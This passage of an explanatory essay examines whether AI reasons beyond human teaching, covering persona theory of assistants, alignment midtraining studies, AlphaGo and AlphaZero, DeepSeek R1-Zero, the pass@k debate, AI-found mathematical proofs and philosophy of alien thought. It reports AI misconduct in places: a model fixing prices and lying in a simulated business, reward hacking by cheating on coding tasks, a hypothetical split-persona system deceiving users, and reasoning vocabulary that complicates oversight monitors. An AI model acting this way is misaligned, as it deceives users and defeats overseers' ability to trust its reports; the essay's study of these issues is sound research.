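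Later training could undo some of this alignment. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models became less aligned, and they complied with between 20% and 60% of one set of harmful requests, up from about 2%. The model that had seen the comments from the start still had the best values, and mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. These models are tiny by current standards. The researchers also inferred the models' choices from the probabilities assigned to each option, because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely.

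A cheaper method is to add documents after pretraining, which can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they should have, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. It also found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective.

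### Having the concept before the goal

People who expect AI to end up with alien goals often compare training to natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet few people care about their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well their genes spread through themselves and their relatives. They care about food, sex and their children, and they use contraception. If selection for genetic fitness didn't make humans want it, perhaps training won't make AI want what developers train it for.

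Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have made humans want genetic fitness, because until quite recently no human had a concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers start training it to be honest and helpful. When they reward honest answers, the training can build on a concept the model already has. Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape what the model wants. He adds that simple methods have produced fairly good behaviour even in situations that differ from the training, which would be surprising if the models' minds were extremely alien.

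The argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but it shows only that good values are possible. Carlsmith recalls the old warning that an AI could be like a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care. A successful con man understands honesty very well, because he has to know what an honest man would say. GPT-4o already had concepts of harm and honesty, yet training on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed how it behaved. Carlsmith also finds it quite plausible that current systems' motives would turn out to be strange if people really understood how those systems make decisions.

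### The wrong humans

An AI with a thoroughly human character might still cheat people. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulated business, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Both are familiar human behaviours that traders engaged in long before computers existed.

Marks and colleagues accept this and find it somewhat reassuring. If an AI misbehaves out of ambition, paranoia or resentment, people at least know what to look for and have plenty of human examples to compare it with. But they also note that many of the AIs in fiction are terrible role models, and that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world. The traits developers want may also be rare in human writing, since few characters in novels are comfortable with being switched off or having their personality rewritten.

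The training text is also becoming less purely human. It now includes a great deal about earlier AI systems, and Marks and colleagues think this already influences the characters that newer models play. Future assistants may resemble older assistants as well as people.

### Does the character survive reinforcement learning?

The persona theory is most plausible when post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. But reinforcement learning can also teach things that pretraining did not. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so their pursuit of victory did not come from a human character. In its own summary of the theory, Anthropic raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI less persona-like.

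Marks and colleagues describe a way this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked. But the system as a whole deceives the user, and someone who studied both characters closely would find nothing wrong with either.

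Some evidence suggests that post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant, but it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many variations, the version with only pretraining usually stayed near fifty-fifty. The Assistant's preferences may affect how the model writes other characters, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

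The blog post *RL creates split personas* warns that a model may learn to become whichever character earns the most reward in each setting. Suppose a model gets a high score by cheating on a hard programming task. It could learn that cheating is fine in general, or only in tasks like this one. Other training punishes the general lesson but leaves the narrow one in place. The model might then give thoughtful advice in conversation but cheat ruthlessly in long programming jobs. The post suggests that this may help explain the security incidents of 2026. If so, more training in good character won't solve the problem while other training still rewards bad conduct.

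The post presents no new experiments and acknowledges that there may be another explanation, in which a single character learns to work out what the grader rewards. A comment on the post cites an Anthropic finding that complicates the earlier results on cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 became strongly reward-seeking after training on a broad range of real cheats, but it did not develop emergent misalignment. Training on cheats can therefore make a model focus too much on its score without making it behave badly in general.

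The most direct test of whether early influences last is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* from March 2026. The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. The third got neither set. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

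On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were small. The early reading had lost most of its influence outside these familiar questions. In ordinary conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs did about as well on most tests as the copy that had read about bad ones. When the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three copies were too close to tell apart.

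But behaviour improved on all but one of the conversation tests as the reinforcement learning went on, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning turns a good character bad. OpenAI also used only one kind of document, added it after pretraining, and did nothing afterwards to connect the Assistant with the AIs in the documents. Minder and colleagues found that starting early and making that connection both mattered. They have not yet tested whether the character they trained survives reinforcement learning, and they list this as an open problem.

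Smaller studies suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how small models answered before and after post-training when told to respond as particular kinds of people. The instructions generally shifted the answers in the same direction both times, but by very different amounts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks made models' performance depend less on which character they were told to play, but also made them play it less faithfully. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that enough ordinary training on example answers, even for harmless tasks, moved models toward the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. This drift almost disappeared when the training also penalised models for straying too far from their earlier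 behaviour.

None of these studies tracks an assistant's character through reinforcement learning on the scale that leading companies now use. Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but that their theory did not seem to get worse at predicting assistants' behavior. They describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement, and they think the theory could become much less useful as post-training continues to grow.

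## Has AI already reasoned in ways people did not teach it?

If reinforcement learning can move a model away from the characters in its training text, it might also move the model away from the text's ways of reasoning. Samuel's checkers program gave an early hint of this when it found weights he did not have, but he had chosen the features himself. Since 2016, AI systems have gone much further, first in board games and then in mathematics.

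### Go with and without human teachers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. The game has far too many continuations for a computer to try them all, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring an unfinished board, like the one Samuel wrote for checkers. Even so, in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

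Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a neural network for AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The program then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. A second network learned from these games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead through promising moves and used the second network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

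On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but they believed that on the fifth it gave away too much territory along the side. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. Metz (2016) reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand. The program could therefore predict what people would do, but its own look-ahead led it to do something else.

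Calling a move unlikely for a human proves little. In the fourth game, Lee won after playing a brilliant move of his own, the 78th, which AlphaGo had also given odds of one in ten thousand.

DeepMind then trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with only the rules and played random moves at first. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after about four hours of training.

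For each position, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The program then looks ahead, spending most of its search on moves that the network rates highly or that turn out well. Suppose the network gives a move 10%, but the move turns out so well that the program spends 60% of its search on it. Training then pushes the network's 10% toward 60%. It also pushes the estimate of who will win toward the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Samuel's program had also looked ahead to correct its earlier judgements, but AlphaZero needed no list of features.

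AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them in favour of its own variations. It was surprisingly late to understand ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. AlphaGo Zero had therefore learned something about Go that a program does not learn by copying good players.

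Games are an unusually favourable case, though. The rules are exact, it is always clear who won, and a computer can easily play millions of rounds. Most of what language models do has no comparable advantages, and mathematics and programming come closest.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary pretrained model. Developers usually show such a model worked examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step. It gave the model problems with checkable answers and compared each solution's score with the average for all the model's attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct solution scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one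 0.25 below. The only other reward was for using the right format.

On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. In one solution, it interrupted its algebra with the words "aha moment".

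The aha moment was less original than it looked. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek's pretrained model wrote such remarks before any reinforcement learning. People had been writing "wait, let me check that" on the internet for decades. The study also traced part of the growth in response length to the training formula, which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn when to use these human habits without anyone demonstrating it.

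R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, and its writing was often hard to read. For the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly. Perhaps the model handled some steps better in one language than in the other, or perhaps any extra demand on a model makes it perform a little worse.

Some of OpenAI's models have developed an odd vocabulary. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning of the model o3 was full of words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers", often used in senses that no dictionary gives. This matters to people who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it is weak evidence of inhuman thought, because people also write in ways that can baffle outsiders,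 as doctors do in their notes. OpenAI also tries not to grade the reasoning, so training doesn't remove odd words that do no harm to the final answer.

### New reasoning or better aim?

Researchers disagree about why R1-Zero's score more than quadrupled. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have made the model succeed more often on problems the pretrained model could already solve occasionally.

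A measure called pass@k helps to tell these apart. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems. A pretrained model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of six problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

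| Average over the ten problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained model** | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model looks far more capable when each model gets one attempt, but with fifty attempts the pretrained model solves almost all the problems, while the trained model still solves only six.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt or a few at each problem. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them. Given enough attempts, a pretrained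 model could solve almost every problem that its reinforcement-trained version could. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

One reply is that pass@k overstates how well the pretrained models reason. Answers to contest problems are often whole numbers, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and checked some of the hardest problems by hand, finding at least one valid solution for most of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another AI to check the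 reasoning on a larger scale. When they counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the pretrained one on recent contest problems, even with many attempts.

Others objected that the training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the pretrained model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the pretrained model had been weakest. On familiar mathematics, training sometimes brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts at each problem.

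In the clearest experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that it could not have met them before. One operation might reverse a string and another might double it. Reinforcement learning on tasks that combined two operations then enabled the model to combine three or more, which it had never practised. Training on worked examples of the same two-step tasks did not have this effect.

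There is also newer evidence for the other side. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, came close to the results of reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them, without any training. They drew answers from pretrained models by a slower method that favours solutions to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why the studies disagree. Its small models learned only from artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when the problems were slightly too hard for them and pretraining had covered at least a little of the relevant material. It added little on problems they had already mastered.

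The two sides are closer than they sound, because the difference between drawing out an ability and creating one shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. If a pretrained model gets each step of a 200-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed in about 13% of attempts. Training can therefore put a proof within a model's reach even when the pretrained model could already do each step.

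By late 2026 the most important evidence came from new mathematical results rather than contest problems. In October OpenAI released several hundred such results at once, and most of them came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's coverage as summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Nobody had written solutions to these problems before, so pretraining can only have supplied the parts. Whether the skill extends beyond mathematics is less certain. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks such models may still struggle to plan a wedding.

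### What AI found in mathematics

In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said his field prizes problems like the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians were fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. His distinction is useful for judging what AI has found since.

The **unit distance conjecture** is about how many pairs of dots on a flat sheet of paper can be exactly one inch apart. Seven dots can form at most 12 such pairs, as in a regular hexagon with one-inch sides and a dot in the middle. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that *n* dots in a suitable square grid form slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large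 enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. There is a fixed δ above zero for which arbitrarily large arrangements of n dots have more than n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each dot well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. The model replaced the ordinary grid with patterns from much larger number systems, which number theorists had studied since the 1960s for unrelated reasons.

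People chose the problem, and the model produced the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then verified it, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In Tao's terms, the proof made a new connection. The number theory and Erdős's idea of using numbers to place the dots were both old, but in 80 years nobody had combined them this way.

**Matrix multiplication.** A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including to run AI. With the method students learn, multiplying two square matrices takes eight times as much work when their width doubles. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that reduced this factor to seven, and later improvements brought it down to about 5.2. The factor can't be less than four, because a matrix of twice the width has four times as many entries, and many researchers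 expected someone to reach four eventually.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices. It multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about n^(9/4) operations, so doubling *n* increases the number of operations about 4.76 times. On 24 November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent lower than 9/4. Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since re-proved the October result.

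The proof of the limit is more remarkable than the faster method. A search might come across one faster method, but a proof that nothing is faster has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Earlier techniques had never shown that the exponent was above 2, so the model must have done something they could not. That could be a new type of mathematics or a combination that people had overlooked, and we can't tell which from the result alone. People posed the question, but many of them expected a different answer, so the model was not simply confirming a popular guess.

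**The Riemann hypothesis.** There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula predicts about 130 more. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. For a limit of one million, that square root is 1,000.

This time a person guided much of the work. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge says he was trying to combine two very different ideas that had already worked together in a simplified setting. By his account, he led Claude to the right version of the real problem, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the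 company that makes Claude.

The strategy comes from the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simple way to prove part of a related theorem about counting the solutions of equations. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that is zero several times over at each one. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so more repeats at each solution mean a lower limit on the number of solutions. For example, if a polynomial of degree 100 is zero five times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

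Repeated zeros involve differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. They chained many lifts together, each replacing one repeat. Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *x*. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

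Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it possible to see why the length matters. The proof bounds the size of one large determinant from below and from above. If we treat two nearly equal dimensions as equal, the two bounds give

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I

Here *R* measures how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value, *m* is the number of links, *A* is a quantity common to both bounds, and *L* and *I* are errors. *A* cancels, which leaves

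R ≤ (4L + 2I) ÷ m

A longer chain therefore puts a tighter limit on any excess of primes, as long as the errors stay under control. With about √x links, the rescaled limit shrinks at almost exactly the rate the Riemann hypothesis requires. Liu's version uses the smallest power of two that is at least √x, so the chain has 128 links when *x* = 10,000.

Almost everything in the proof was already known. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the last 50 years of number theory in it, and Liu needed only results from the existing literature to write it out. The new part was using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. This looks like the new connection that Tao had in mind, though Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

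This was more than recombination. Human mathematicians also build on what others have proved, and if it had been easy to see which parts to combine, someone would have done so in 167 years. Experts did not expect a proof soon. Tao had speculated about 2050 for one made with AI, and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected 2035. Some other AI results owe more to people. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used an approach that two mathematicians had developed, according to Scientific American. At the other extreme, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result that nobody had requested.

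### "Had not" and "could not have"

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be the "Move 37" of mathematics. The comparison is apt because no human had thought of either one, which we can establish by looking at what people have done. To show that no human *could* have thought of them, we would have to know the limits of what people can do with more time, better teachers or a lucky idea.

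Move 37 is an example of reasoning that people had not done but could have. Two games later, Lee found an equally improbable move without a machine's help. AlphaZero's style of play is another example, since chess grandmasters have learned some of its ideas, though none of them could beat it. R1-Zero's reasoning was not clearly new to people at all. Nobody had shown it how to check its work, but people had been checking theirs for a long time.

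Someone who knew both subjects well could have found the unit distance construction at any time in the past few decades. The same is true of the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra by another Anthropic model, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster way of multiplying matrices, but they already knew it existed, so their work shows that people can reach the result, not that they would have found it unaided. The proof that no method is faster was less than two weeks old in early December, too new to support a claim about human limits.

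The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for something people could not have done themselves, because few people, if any, master all the mathematics in it. Landymore reports that a version in ordinary language was about 60,000 pages long, which nobody could have written in six weeks. But much of that length came from haste. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the proof's 17 million lines of code to about 76,000. Liu's written version, for which he also used AI, is around 700 pages long, and mathematicians have written longer proofs. Claude's clear advantages over them were speed and breadth, and a large group of specialists might have made up for both over several decades.

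## Could there be thoughts that no human can follow?

A proof that specialists might have found in several decades is still within human reach. A thought would be beyond people in a stricter sense if nobody could understand it, even with the best teacher, the best notation and unlimited time. Philosophers argued about whether such thoughts exist long before any machine might have them, and they had little to go on except imagination and analogy. Now there is some evidence, because researchers have extracted ideas from a program that plays chess better than any human and tried to teach them to grandmasters, and mathematicians are reading proofs that AI wrote.

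### Minds with a ceiling

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a species whose members never think beyond the level of a nine-year-old. We could translate their language into ours, but none of them can ever understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If we did not exist, nobody would understand the equations, yet electricity would work just as it does now. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position, and that a higher being could know things we cannot conceive of.

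Nagel's story shows that a truth can exist even if nobody can understand it, but it doesn't show that any truth is beyond human understanding. His people may lack one particular ability, such as reasoning with abstract symbols, and a mind that has it may be able to understand anything. They would then be like people who can't read, while we would be like slow readers, who can still read any book in the library.

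Another philosopher, Colin McGinn, argued that human minds can't grasp whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can never form the concepts needed to understand it, as a rat's mind is closed to algebra. He argued that introspection reveals our experiences but not how the brain produces them. Nor do we observe experiences when we examine a brain, and the concepts we invent to explain its cells will only describe more physical processes. McGinn didn't think the answer was supernatural, and he allowed that a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

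The step about what we can invent is the doubtful one. Nobody has seen curved space-time, but physicists reached the idea through mathematics developed for other purposes. A long record of failure is also poor evidence that a problem is beyond human understanding, as the long wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows.

### Could we recognise an untranslatable mind?

Donald Davidson gave a different argument against the idea of wholly alien thought in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose someone says that a creature has a language full of true sentences, none of which we could ever translate. Davidson asked what "true" could mean here. We understand what it means for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we can say that it is true if snow is white, which is already a translation. Without any translation, we have no grounds for calling the creature's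 noises true, or even a language.

He made a similar point about partial differences. If a man says that whales are fish, we can recognize this as a disagreement about whales only because he agrees with us about the sea, swimming and much else.

Nagel replied that a philosopher among his nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lies beyond their understanding. Another limitation is that Davidson's argument is about entire languages. An AI could share our concepts of cats and contracts and still have a few ideas that we can't translate.

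Success can also be evidence of thought. If a machine predicted earthquakes to the day for 30 years and gave reasons that looked like gibberish to every geologist, we would have good grounds for thinking that the reasons meant something. Davidson could answer that the machine was a reliable instrument rather than a thinker, but people living near a fault line would still want to know what it was detecting.

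### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. Like Turing in his reply to Lovelace, he starts from the fact that even a simple computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time. A person with enough paper can also follow any program step by step. Deutsch concludes that a superior mind could surpass ours only in speed or memory, and that people can make up for both with tools.

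Following every step of a calculation is different from understanding it. Suppose a chess program needs a billion multiplications to evaluate a position. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in about 317 years and have the program's evaluation, but would still not know what makes it right.

Deutsch means more by explaining than executing steps, so the universality of computers isn't enough to support his argument. People understand a long argument by breaking it into parts, grasping each part, and then treating it as a single unit in the next stage. They could understand any explanation this way if every explanation broke into parts small enough for a human mind to hold, but nobody has shown that all explanations do. The proof checker Lean always breaks a proof into tiny steps, but a reader can accept every step and still not understand the idea behind the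 proof.

Even if Deutsch is right, the exception he allows is very large. No one lives long enough to learn an explanation that takes ten thousand years, so a person could understand it only in principle.

### Do different minds find the same concepts?

If different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, people will already have, or could learn, most of an AI's ideas. The **natural abstraction hypothesis**, which alignment researcher John Wentworth described in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), predicts roughly this. A balloon contains far too many molecules to track, but almost everything the gas does to its surroundings depends on a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world can be summarized this briefly, that human concepts correspond to these summaries, and that many other kinds of mind would learn the same concepts.

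The argument depends on which information is useful, and this varies with what a mind can sense, what it wants and how much it can compute. For example, a mind that could follow every molecule would need the concept of temperature much less.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea that is easier to test, called the **Platonic representation hypothesis**. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato, who thought the things we see are like shadows of a deeper reality.

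A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Comparing two networks' lists directly is useless, because the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Researchers instead compare how the items relate to each other within each network. They have several ways of doing this:

- **Mutual nearest neighbours** measures whether two networks place the same items close together. If one network's nearest neighbours for "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "horse", and another's are "wolf", "cat" and "sheep", they share two out of three. Averaging this over all items gives the score.
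- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, including those far apart, and gives a number from 0 to 1.
- **Model stitching** joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to see whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether the parts are interchangeable.

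Some agreement comes from luck. If two networks each pick 10 neighbours at random from 1,000 items, 1% of their picks will match on average. If they pick from only 20 items, half will match.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) called the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", both among AI models and between models and the human brain, but noted that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasoned that if models and brains converge on the same representation, larger models should resemble brain activity more closely, and so should models that learn a wider range of tasks or learn from both pictures and text.

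The main challenge came from Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. For example, they have more layers, and a researcher who reports the best match among more pairs of layers will find a better one by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how similar the models look after random shuffling. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared from CKA and other global measures, but remained for nearest neighbours. Larger models increasingly agree on which things are closest to each other, but not on how close they are.

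Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the question, before the layers that produce an answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar models' internal representations are, while trained ones scored 0.612. The study concludes that learning makes models differ. A simpler lesson is that a raw CKA score is weak evidence about concepts, since an untrained model doesn't have any. But the finding about layers suggests that two models could process a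 problem similarly and then reason about it differently.

All this evidence is weaker when applied to alien minds, because language models learn from much the same human writing. Their agreement is like that of students who used the same textbook. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For a language model, much of that structure is the people who wrote its training text.

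AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without seeing a human game or being rewarded for playing or thinking like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its network's internal activity. This shows that a machine can arrive at human concepts without learning them from humans, though this is more likely in chess, which has fixed rules and one clear aim, than in politics or art.

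### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero also seems to have had concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to people.

The researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger in the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred than in those it rejected. Such a pattern might represent the idea behind the plan. Many of the patterns they found represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these did not clearly fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

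The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

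| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and bishop worth six, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

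The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. One of the concepts they failed to learn involved giving up some of the king's safety to gain space. Schut and colleagues suggest that this may have been hard because human players learn early to protect the king, and that more examples might have helped.

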